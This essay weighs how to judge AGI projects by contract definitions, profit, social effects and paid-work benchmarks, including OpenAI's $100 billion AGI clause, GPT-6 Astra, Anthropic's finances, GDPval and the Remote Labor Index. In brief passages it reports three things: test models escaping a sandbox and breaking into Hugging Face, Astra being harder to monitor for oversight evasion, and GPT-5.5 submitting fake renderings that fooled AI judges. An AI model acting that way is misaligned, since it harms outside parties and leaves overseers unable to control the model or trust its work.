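# Measuring the Success of AGI Projects: Commercial, Social and Ethical Measures

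## Kinds of success, and the $100 billion definition of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, so whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which one a speaker uses. Several companies say they aim to build AGI. The best known is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

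An AGI project is an organisation's whole effort to build and deploy AGI, not any single model it releases. There is no settled way to tell whether such a project is succeeding. Investors look at revenue, engineers look at test scores, and other people ask whether lives have improved or whether the company has behaved decently. A project can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

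For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder, made valuable rights depend on whether AGI existed, so the companies needed a way to tell. At one stage they settled on profit, with a threshold of about $100 billion.

### From the Charter to the contract

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". These are separate criteria, because a machine could reach the capability threshold in the definition without benefiting all of humanity.

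OpenAI's Charter said that its main fiduciary duty (the legal term for an obligation to put someone else's interests first) was to humanity. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build AGI that benefits humanity. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI could therefore succeed under its Charter even if it had nothing left to sell.

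OpenAI still had to pay for computers. In July 2019 it announced that it would cover the cost by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, since building its own product would have changed its focus. Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied computing infrastructure, as recounted in The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The deal included an unusual clause under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, so investors could profit only from technology developed before AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the clause's successive wordings.

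*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that some Microsoft executives disliked the clause from the start and thought it arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it because the company was far behind in AI.

The executives had a point, because "most economically valuable work" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wage bill. It may or may not include manual work such as surgery and plumbing. The wording also leaves open whether a machine must outperform average workers or the best ones, and whether it has outperformed them if it does the work better but at ten times the cost. This vagueness does little harm in a mission statement, where no other party stands to lose from a generous reading. Under the contract, however, OpenAI would recover its technology and Microsoft would lose it on the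 day AGI arrived, so each had a motive to interpret the words to its own advantage.

Even in the Charter, OpenAI set a numerical threshold for the one commitment that the arrival of AGI would oblige it to act on. It wrote that its promise to help a rival would typically take effect at "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

### What the $100 billion measured

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement that defined AGI. They did not disclose the terms, but the technology news site The Information reported them in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under the reported terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, The Decoder's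 summary of the report, describes a second condition, close to the Charter's, which required the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

The $100 billion figure was the total of the maximum profits OpenAI had promised its early investors. It was based on what OpenAI might owe them, not on an estimate of what a general intelligence can do. If those investors had held claims to $50 billion, the same system would have counted as AGI at half the profit.

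This is quite a sensible way to end a business relationship. The investors get everything they bargained for, and then the technology goes back to an organisation with wider duties. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's nonprofit board hands the investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to working for humanity. Accountants also know how to audit profit, and it is at least some evidence that a system does work people value enough to pay for.

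The $100 billion threshold is much odder as a definition of AGI. A narrow product could in principle earn that much without general intelligence. The work-based condition guarded against counting such a product as AGI, but nothing stopped the contract from excluding a fully general system that earned too little. That could happen if its makers gave it away, or if several rivals had such systems and competition pushed the price down to cost.

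The definition still required some of the judgement that the number was meant to remove, because "ability to generate" meant that somebody had to conclude that OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion, even if they had not yet done so. The Decoder noted that the company was running at a loss at the time and expected no annual profit before 2029. AGI was therefore many years away if the money had to be earned first, but it might come much sooner if a convincing forecast was enough, and the two companies would then be arguing again.

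The companies had put a dollar figure on the Charter's capability threshold, but the reported definition includes nothing equivalent to the Charter's aim of benefiting humanity. Its profit condition concerns returns to early investors, and OpenAI could have met it whether or not anyone else gained.

### How the clause ended

Jin reported that by mid-2025 Microsoft wanted either to remove the clause or to have exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. The companies compromised in October 2025, in an agreement that also gave Microsoft's backing to OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI.

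The verdict on AGI would now have smaller consequences. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. A finding by the panel that AGI had been reached would still end revenue sharing between the companies and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, limits on computing power would apply. These limits added a second numerical proxy for capability to the contract. The announcement did not include a definition of AGI for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

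Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the condition. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause. The companies can now tell when the payments end without having to define intelligence.

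OpenAI was also putting less weight on the term elsewhere. Sam Altman, its chief executive, published new company principles that same month, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as concerned less with a future AGI than with the present and with power.

### The "AGI era" remark

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates ordinary software much as a person does, filling in forms and moving between spreadsheets and web pages. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". News outlets ran headlines saying that AGI had arrived, though Brockman's own statement was more guarded.

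Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified and added, "I think we're there". He guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he also said AGI had come in pieces, not in the single moment he once predicted. In an interview recorded before the launch, he was less specific about the model, saying that the previous one, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, according to the Chinese-language account in 卜's *OpenAI总裁*.

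Brockman did not declare on OpenAI's behalf that it had achieved AGI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI and that the view was Brockman's own. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he did not name a test Astra had to pass, or a sum it had to earn, to count as AGI. He also did not claim that OpenAI had met the Charter's other criterion, benefit to all of humanity.

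Reporters supplied the missing standard themselves, and their standards differed. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's definition. The Next Web used "generally smarter than humans", a phrase that appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*. Forlini recalled a standard of *all* economically valuable work, whereas the Charter has "most". Information Age, which found experts doubtful of Brockman's claim, wrote that AGI usually means a system as intelligent as humans. One model could easily meet some of these standards and fail the others.

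Altman had dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before, according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*, a digest of the Guardian's coverage. Siegler thought that Brockman was now using it as a marketing term because doing so no longer had any downside for the company. The dates fit this reading. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel, whose decision would have affected revenue. By September 2026, calling a model AGI had no effect on payments between OpenAI and Microsoft. Brockman's remark is therefore weak evidence of Astra's abilities, though none of this counts against them.

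### Four kinds of measure

Much of the confusion in this history comes from treating different kinds of measure as the same. It helps to sort them into four kinds.

A capability measure records what a system can do under test. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests reasoning in situations the system has not met before. Forlini reported that Astra scored 66% on it with the standard set-up and 99.9% with a richer set of tools around the model, while OpenAI's previous best model had scored 7.8%. A capability score therefore depends partly on the software around the model. Benchmarks that score AI on work people do for pay are also capability measures, although their results are often given in dollars.

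Commercial measures are based on a company's market results, such as revenue, profit, valuation and number of paying users. In October 2025, Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, which valued the whole company at about $500 billion. That valuation reflected what investors expected to earn.

Social measures cover effects on people or society that market prices don't fully reflect, such as effects on health, relationships or the distribution of income. For example, Brockman said in the pre-launch interview that 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and a social measure would be how many of them become healthier.

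An ethical measure judges the conduct of a system or its developer against a standard such as honesty, fairness or respect for rights. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious. One can credit the company with candour and still ask whether it should have released the model, a question that sales figures cannot settle.

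### Four ways a measure can mislead

Brockman's figure of 300 million is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Nearly every practical measure is a proxy. The count of health questions would go up if ChatGPT gave excellent advice and people came back for more, but also if the advice was bad and left them anxious.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people or systems start to optimise for it. For example, if OpenAI had tried to meet the profit condition in the 2023 agreement as fast as it could, it might have raised its prices and cut its research budget. Profits would then have come sooner and AGI most likely later, even though profits counted as a sign of AGI under the contract.

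Some effects never appear in the company's accounts. These include externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone who is neither buyer nor seller. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models under test had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the price of ChatGPT does not include whatever the break-in cost Hugging Face.

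Measuring success also requires considering the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the system or project. Astra's main selling point was its ability to use a computer, but Anthropic, a rival developer, had offered an early version of that ability in 2024, and Perplexity followed in February 2026. Without Astra, many of its customers would have used one of those. Astra's benefit is what it adds beyond these alternatives, which may be large but is less than the value of everything people do with it. The benefit of OpenAI as a whole is harder to estimate, because its rivals might have progressed more slowly without it, and nobody can test whether they would have.

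### Does AGI exist, is the company thriving, are people better off?

Whether AGI exists, whether the company is doing well, and whether people are better off are three different questions, and people often answer one with evidence for another. The first depends on definitions and tests, and the second on the company's accounts. The third requires comparing people's lives with what they would otherwise have been, including the lives of those who never bought the company's products.

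The 2023 contract defined AGI with a $100 billion figure that is suited to measuring the company's success. A company can achieve AGI without commercial success. If Brockman's opinion and OpenAI's own 2024 forecast are both right, AGI arrived in 2026, three years before the company's first annual profit. A firm may also grow rich on a product that nobody would call general.

Neither answer settles whether people are better off. Siegler complained that AGI was supposedly here, yet a computer still could not get his mother home from the airport. The Charter allowed for the reverse case, in which OpenAI stands aside, a rival finishes the work, and humanity gains while OpenAI's shareholders may not. Still, a company does not usually earn large profits for long unless its customers think the product is worth the price, and that is a starting point for judging AGI projects by their commercial results.

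## The case for judging by revenue and profit

A customer who pays for an AI system gives up whatever else the money would have bought. She has no reason to flatter the company that made it, and she can cancel if it stops being useful. Revenue combines millions of these decisions into a measure of what people think the company's work is worth, and payment is harder to fake than praise. Those who would judge AGI projects by their commercial results start from this argument, and some of the most influential economics of the last century supports them.

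### Knowledge that no planner has

To rank every use of its computing power by how much good each does, an AI company would have to compare a Danish bookkeeper's month-end accounts with a chemist's search for a catalyst, and both with a few hundred million other uses. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority can do this well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among many people. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a steamer about to sail half empty. Much of this knowledge could never reach a planner as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in details on which a good decision may depend.

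Prices get around the problem. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because a source of supply has gone or because someone has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, so users buy less tin and demand shifts to substitutes, though few of the people involved know the cause or need to. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system. He thought it worked imperfectly but moved people in the right direction without anyone giving orders.

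In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments. These cost significantly more than multi-year contracts, according to the share prospectus quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The price gave Anthropic a reason to keep the chips for work that customers valued highly and to look for cheaper capacity, even if it did not know who else wanted them.

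Its sales figures provide the same kind of information. An idle chat and a week's worth of programming can look the same in a count of messages, but customers pay much more for the programming. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Rijo also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Some companies surely bought Claude because their rivals had, but that explains a first purchase better than it explains a ninefold increase in spending.

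### Managers with one goal and managers with several

Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that corporate executives should not use company money to benefit society, even if they knew how, because they are employees of the shareholders. An executive who gives up profit for a social aim is spending the shareholders' money, or the customers' if prices rise, or the workers' if wages fall. Friedman called this taxation by someone no voter had chosen.

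He also doubted that the executive would spend it well. An executive who holds down prices to fight inflation may only leave customers with more to spend elsewhere, or cause shortages. Shareholders chose him for his skill at running a company, which doesn't make him an expert on inflation. An AI executive who sets out to benefit humanity has a much harder version of the same problem.

Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension at once. If the board tells a manager to raise both profit and users' wellbeing, she has no instructions for when one rises and the other falls. Whatever she does, she can point to the goal that improved. Anthropic's directors are in roughly this position. The company's prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),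 describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its opening pages do not specify how much of one is worth giving up for another. Experts interviewed by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, said that the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

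Jensen's logic is sound, but it shows only that a manager needs a single objective. A weighted sum of profits and lives saved would also be a single objective. Market value has the advantage that outsiders can observe it, whereas the managers would probably choose the weights in such a sum.

Friedman's objection to spending other people's money is weaker in Anthropic's case. He accepted that if owners set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, its manager's job is to provide that service. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares could read in the opening pages of the prospectus that returns were not the company's only purpose. Friedman's doubt about whether executives know how to do good still applies.

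### Revenue as a means to the mission

The companies have a more practical reason for caring about revenue. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a loop in which better models attract more use, and revenue from that use pays for the research and infrastructure behind the next models. OpenAI made the same case for licensing technology to Microsoft in 2019, when the scale was far smaller. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic argues that commercial success allows it to study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. It adds that it must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires it.

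Revenue and profit matter because a lab that cannot afford frontier models will struggle to study their dangers at first hand, and a bankrupt company benefits nobody, however good its intentions. Anthropic's customers seem to have paid most of its bills so far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

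But the argument treats revenue as a means, so the value of revenue depends on what the company spends it on. Friar says that OpenAI spends it on research and infrastructure, and that it judges each investment by the demand it can serve, how soon it becomes productive and whether the returns justify the capital. A safety project that no customer would pay for does badly on all three tests, so it would be funded only if someone at the company overrode them.

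Spending commitments can also make a company dependent on revenue. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), about $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with commitments this large can't easily let its sales fall for the sake of its mission, even if it originally intended to.

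### When profit tracks social gain

Economists who make this case attach conditions to it. Jensen argues that social welfare is greatest when every firm maximises its market value, provided that there are no externalities or monopolies and that all goods have prices. Friedman wanted businesses to stay within the rules of the game, by which he meant open competition "without deception or fraud". The case also rests on an assumption about income, because people with more money to spend have more influence on what a market produces. The AI market of 2026 meets some of these conditions much better than others.

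The AI market is fairly competitive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters would have been about $600 million higher without price cuts and discounts. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. Customers evidently had alternatives. Still, only a handful of companies can make spending commitments on the scale of Anthropic's, and their finances are linked. Anthropic has promised about $121.3 billion to the cloud business of Google, which sells rival models.

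Revenue is also a flawed measure because it leaves out what customers gained from the price cuts. They kept that $600 million, which added to their consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay), but Anthropic did worse by the commercial measure.

Some buyers can judge what they are getting better than others. A firm with a $10 million contract can test Claude's code before using it and compare the results with a competitor's. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her neck usually can't check the answer. A later section also discusses some evidence that people choose systems that harm them.

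Many users pay nothing. OpenAI's products reach more than a billion people a week, and Friar says that advertising supports free access. Advertising revenue reflects what advertisers will pay to reach those people, not what the answers are worth to users.

The absence of externalities is the condition that fails most clearly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic was founded out of concern about this danger, so the warning is more than lawyers' usual practice of listing every conceivable risk in a prospectus. The danger also falls on billions of people who have never bought anything from Anthropic, and its prices include no compensation for them.

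Some externalities are benefits. Friar reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Once a proof like that is public, any mathematician can build on it without paying OpenAI. So profit can understate the social value of an AGI project as well as overstate it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

Revenue also depends on how much customers can spend. A pharmaceutical company that spends $10 million a year on AI adds as much to revenue as 40,000 people who each pay about $20 a month. A rural clinic with no budget adds nothing, however many patients a good system would save. Revenue is a fair summary of social gain only to someone who thinks that the distribution of money is acceptable, or that governments will correct it separately. Whether the distribution is acceptable is a question about justice that can't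 be settled with more market data.

### Harm that donations cannot undo

Friedman's followers answer much of this with a division of labour in which companies make money, shareholders give it away if they wish, and governments deal with externalities. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that companies should serve their shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People buy electric cars and free-range chicken at some cost to themselves. Hart and Zingales ask why someone who would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want a company she partly owns to do the same.

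They argue mainly that making money and doing harm are often inseparable, and they give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could donate the profits to gun control, but it may well be more efficient not to sell the magazines. Donating the profits works only if there is a project that reverses the damage at a reasonable cost, and frequently there isn't one.

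They set this out in a simple model. A company can act cleanly, earning π_clean and harming nobody, or dirtily, earning π_dirty and doing damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who counts it in full. She votes for the clean action if

π_clean > π_dirty − λ*d*

For example, suppose an AI company can release a model now and earn $10 billion, or spend six months making it safer and earn $8 billion. Releasing it now would do $4 billion of damage to other people, which waiting would avoid. Waiting costs the company $2 billion, so any shareholder with a λ above one half would vote to wait. If most shareholders would vote that way, a manager who maximises market value is acting against the owners' wishes.

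The share price would not reflect this. Hart and Zingales assume that people weigh such damage only when they feel responsible for the decision. A shareholder who would vote to wait will therefore pay full price for shares in a company that has already chosen to release.

Under the same model, Friedman is sometimes right. If the damage were $2 billion, equal to the profit lost by waiting, the company would have no advantage over its shareholders in dealing with it. As in the standard example of corporate charity, shareholders could take the extra profit and decide for themselves how much to give away.

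Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund and matches employees' donations at up to three to one. Its founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge is worth about $112 billion, but Canelakes (2026) calls it "voluntary, revocable" in the headline. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) treats the matching scheme as a cost to investors. By Hart and Zingales's reasoning, this corporate charity is mostly money that shareholders could have donated themselves, although even Friedman would allow it if it helped to recruit staff.

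Decisions about when to release a model are different because the same release creates both the profit and the danger, and no donation could reverse a catastrophe. Canelakes also points out that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price, so a reckless release that excited investors would make the gifts worth more.

Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such questions. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), notes that investors increasingly press companies for environmental and social policies that may lower market value, which is hard to explain if they want only money. At Anthropic, however, a special share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the general voting power, so other shareholders could not win a vote against them. The theory is also limited because people outside the company count only as much as its shareholders care about them,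 which matters more for AI than for gun magazines.

### Which number is success?

Someone who accepts the commercial test still has to choose which financial figure to use. Friedman called the criterion of performance straightforward but granted that judging a manager against it might not be easy. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 illustrate that difficulty.

Revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. By that measure the quarter was a great success, even though quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed to about 47% from 144% in the previous quarter. The operating result (revenue minus the costs of running the business) fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. After financing and other items, the net loss was $23.3 billion.

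The net loss is the most alarming of these figures but the least informative. Anthropic's net loss was about $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, and most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When a company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it may have to hand over, and the company records the increase as a loss. Anthropic's loss was therefore largely the result of investors valuing it more highly. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable and says it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same months.

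Besides the expensive short-term computing, the operating loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Judged by operating profit, a company with a duty to benefit humanity therefore looked unsuccessful in the quarter partly because of its charitable giving. Anthropic's own adjusted figures, which exclude both the donations and staff pay in shares, show a profit margin of 15%, down from 19%.

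Market valuation is another measure of commercial success. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That valuation can count as a success or a disappointment, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) compares it with an earlier expectation of $2 trillion.

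The arguments for judging by the market support different measures in this case. Jensen's criterion is total market value, which includes what the noteholders own, so the event that caused the $23.3 billion loss counts as a gain. The funding argument is about cash. Hayek's argument best fits the operating result, which compares what customers pay with what the chips and staff cost. Revenue alone fits none of the arguments particularly well, since a company can increase its sales by charging less than its costs.

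The operating result is probably the best of the four measures, but one quarter's result is weak evidence when a company is buying capacity at emergency prices and paying now for models it will sell later. Anthropic had operating losses of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over the first nine months of 2026, which is close to breaking even. It will take several more years of accounts to tell whether customers value Claude at more than it costs to make.

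## Tests that score AI on paid work

Developers and researchers also test AI models on work that people do for a living, because a company's revenue from its models reveals little about what the newest one can do. Firms take years to adopt a new tool. These paid-work tests come closer than anything else to measuring the threshold in OpenAI's Charter, under which AGI must outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Anyone who builds one has to decide which work counts as valuable and how to judge whether the AI or the human did it better.

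Most earlier tests avoided both decisions by using exam questions or software bugs as tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that even the harder engineering and science tests covered only a tiny part of what people do for a living. Two tests from the autumn of 2025 cover far more of it. OpenAI built one from national wage statistics, and outside researchers built the other from the freelance market.

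### GDPval

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product, as a way to report progress on the company's mission. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for factors such as importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations (retail had only four), whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The list includes lawyers, software developers, registered nurses, concierges and private detectives.

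Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI published 220 of them, which take an expert about seven hours on average.

To score a model's work, a professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without being told which one a human produced. Each comparison takes over an hour. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work to be at least as good as the expert's. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so their rankings partly reflect personal taste. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok, a rival model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

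Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 scored about 39%, up from 12.5% for GPT-4o, which was released a little over a year earlier. According to the news site Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking later reached 70.9% and GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1%.

GDPval covers a narrower range of work than the Charter's threshold, although the two sound similar. In another version of their abstract, Patwardhan and colleagues describe the work as "digital knowledge-work tasks". They left out manual labour and anything that depends on talking to other people, and they gave the model all the necessary information at the start. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and many real requests are at least that vague.

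### What an employer saves

An expert's work on one of the 220 tasks cost $361 on average. GPT-5's attempt was 474 times cheaper, at less than a dollar. But someone has to check the result, which took graders 109 minutes, or about $86 of an expert's time.

Suppose the expert tries the model once and does the job herself if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues give the expected cost as

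M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of doing the job by hand, and w the probability that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5 this comes to about $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or $307. The advantage falls from 474-fold to 1.18-fold, a saving of $54 a task. With GPT-4o the employer would have lost money, because its work was so rarely good enough that the reviews cost more than they saved.

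Under the same formula, higher scores would save more money. If w rose to 0.74 and reviews cost the same, a task would cost about $180, half the price of doing it by hand. Checking would then make up nearly half of the cost, and a better model would reduce that part only if employers trusted it enough to check less.

The formula doesn't account for mistakes. Other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning that the work would do real harm if used, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is roughly one in 55 of all tasks. The model saves about $3,000 over 55 tasks, so if reviewers missed these mistakes and each cost more than that, the employer would have been better off without the model.

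### The missing Astra score

In September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", but OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-6 Astra did not include a GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, given OpenAI's own definition of AGI. The table of professional tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists other benchmarks, including AutomationBench, on which Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%.

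OpenAI does not seem to have published a score since. EconoTimes noted the gap at the end of October in an article on Astra's test results. OpenAI still uses the test. Its 2 December study of business customers, *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), compares GDPval gains with growth in use. But the gains are for GPT-5.6, and the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) includes no GPT-6 score.

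The omission may be because expert grading is slow and expensive, and a test becomes less useful for comparing models once they all beat the human most of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated the second problem and suggested that a strong model could replace the human as the baseline, although the score would then no longer compare AI with people. The omission isn't evidence that Astra would do badly, but it means the claim about AGI rests on tests of other things.

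### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on projects taken from the freelance market. The researchers, mostly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and discarded any that needed physical labour, teamwork or conversation with the client. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, video and data analysis. Each comes with the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours.

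Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, though agreement was easy when an agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

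In October 2025, the best agent on the freelance projects, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, although around the same time it matched or beat experts in 39% of GDPval comparisons. Both tests are meant to cover economically valuable work, but GPT-5 looked like a serious rival to professionals on GDPval and nearly useless on the freelance projects. Those projects were longer than GDPval's tasks, involved far more design and audiovisual work, and earned the agent credit only if the whole job was acceptable.

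Scores have since risen quickly. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Some of the gain came from a new set-up in which a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while other models had $50. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than sixteen times the best result 13 months earlier.

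Anthropic's table also lists a score of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman had in mind. This is the nearest substitute for the missing GDPval score, and it means the model failed on roughly four-fifths of these projects. Remote freelance work is only a small part of the economy, but it should suit an AI that can use a computer and can't do physical work.

The July update also gave a reason to keep human judges. 新智元 reports that AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's results almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Training systems to satisfy AI judges would probably produce more fake renderings, an example of Goodhart's law.

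### Counting projects and counting dollars

Projects differ enormously in price, so an AI with an automation rate of 41.3% could earn more or less than 41.3% of the money. In a hypothetical example, a client has 100 projects worth $100,000 in total, and a model completes 40 of them to an acceptable standard.

| Size of project | Number | Price each | Total value | Completed by the model | Value completed |
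|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | $200 | $12,000 | 38 | $7,600 |
| Medium | 30 | $1,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $2,000 |
| Large | 10 | $5,800 | $58,000 | 0 | $0 |
| All | 100 | | $100,000 | 40 | $9,600 |

Suppose a model completes 40% of the projects in a test, but those projects are worth only $9,600 of the $100,000 total. Its automation rate, the headline figure of the Remote Labor Index, would be 40%. Mazeika and colleagues also report "dollars earned", which would be $9,600. GDPval's headline score resembles the automation rate in that a $13 task counts as much as a $4,000 one, even though Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a dollar value for every task.

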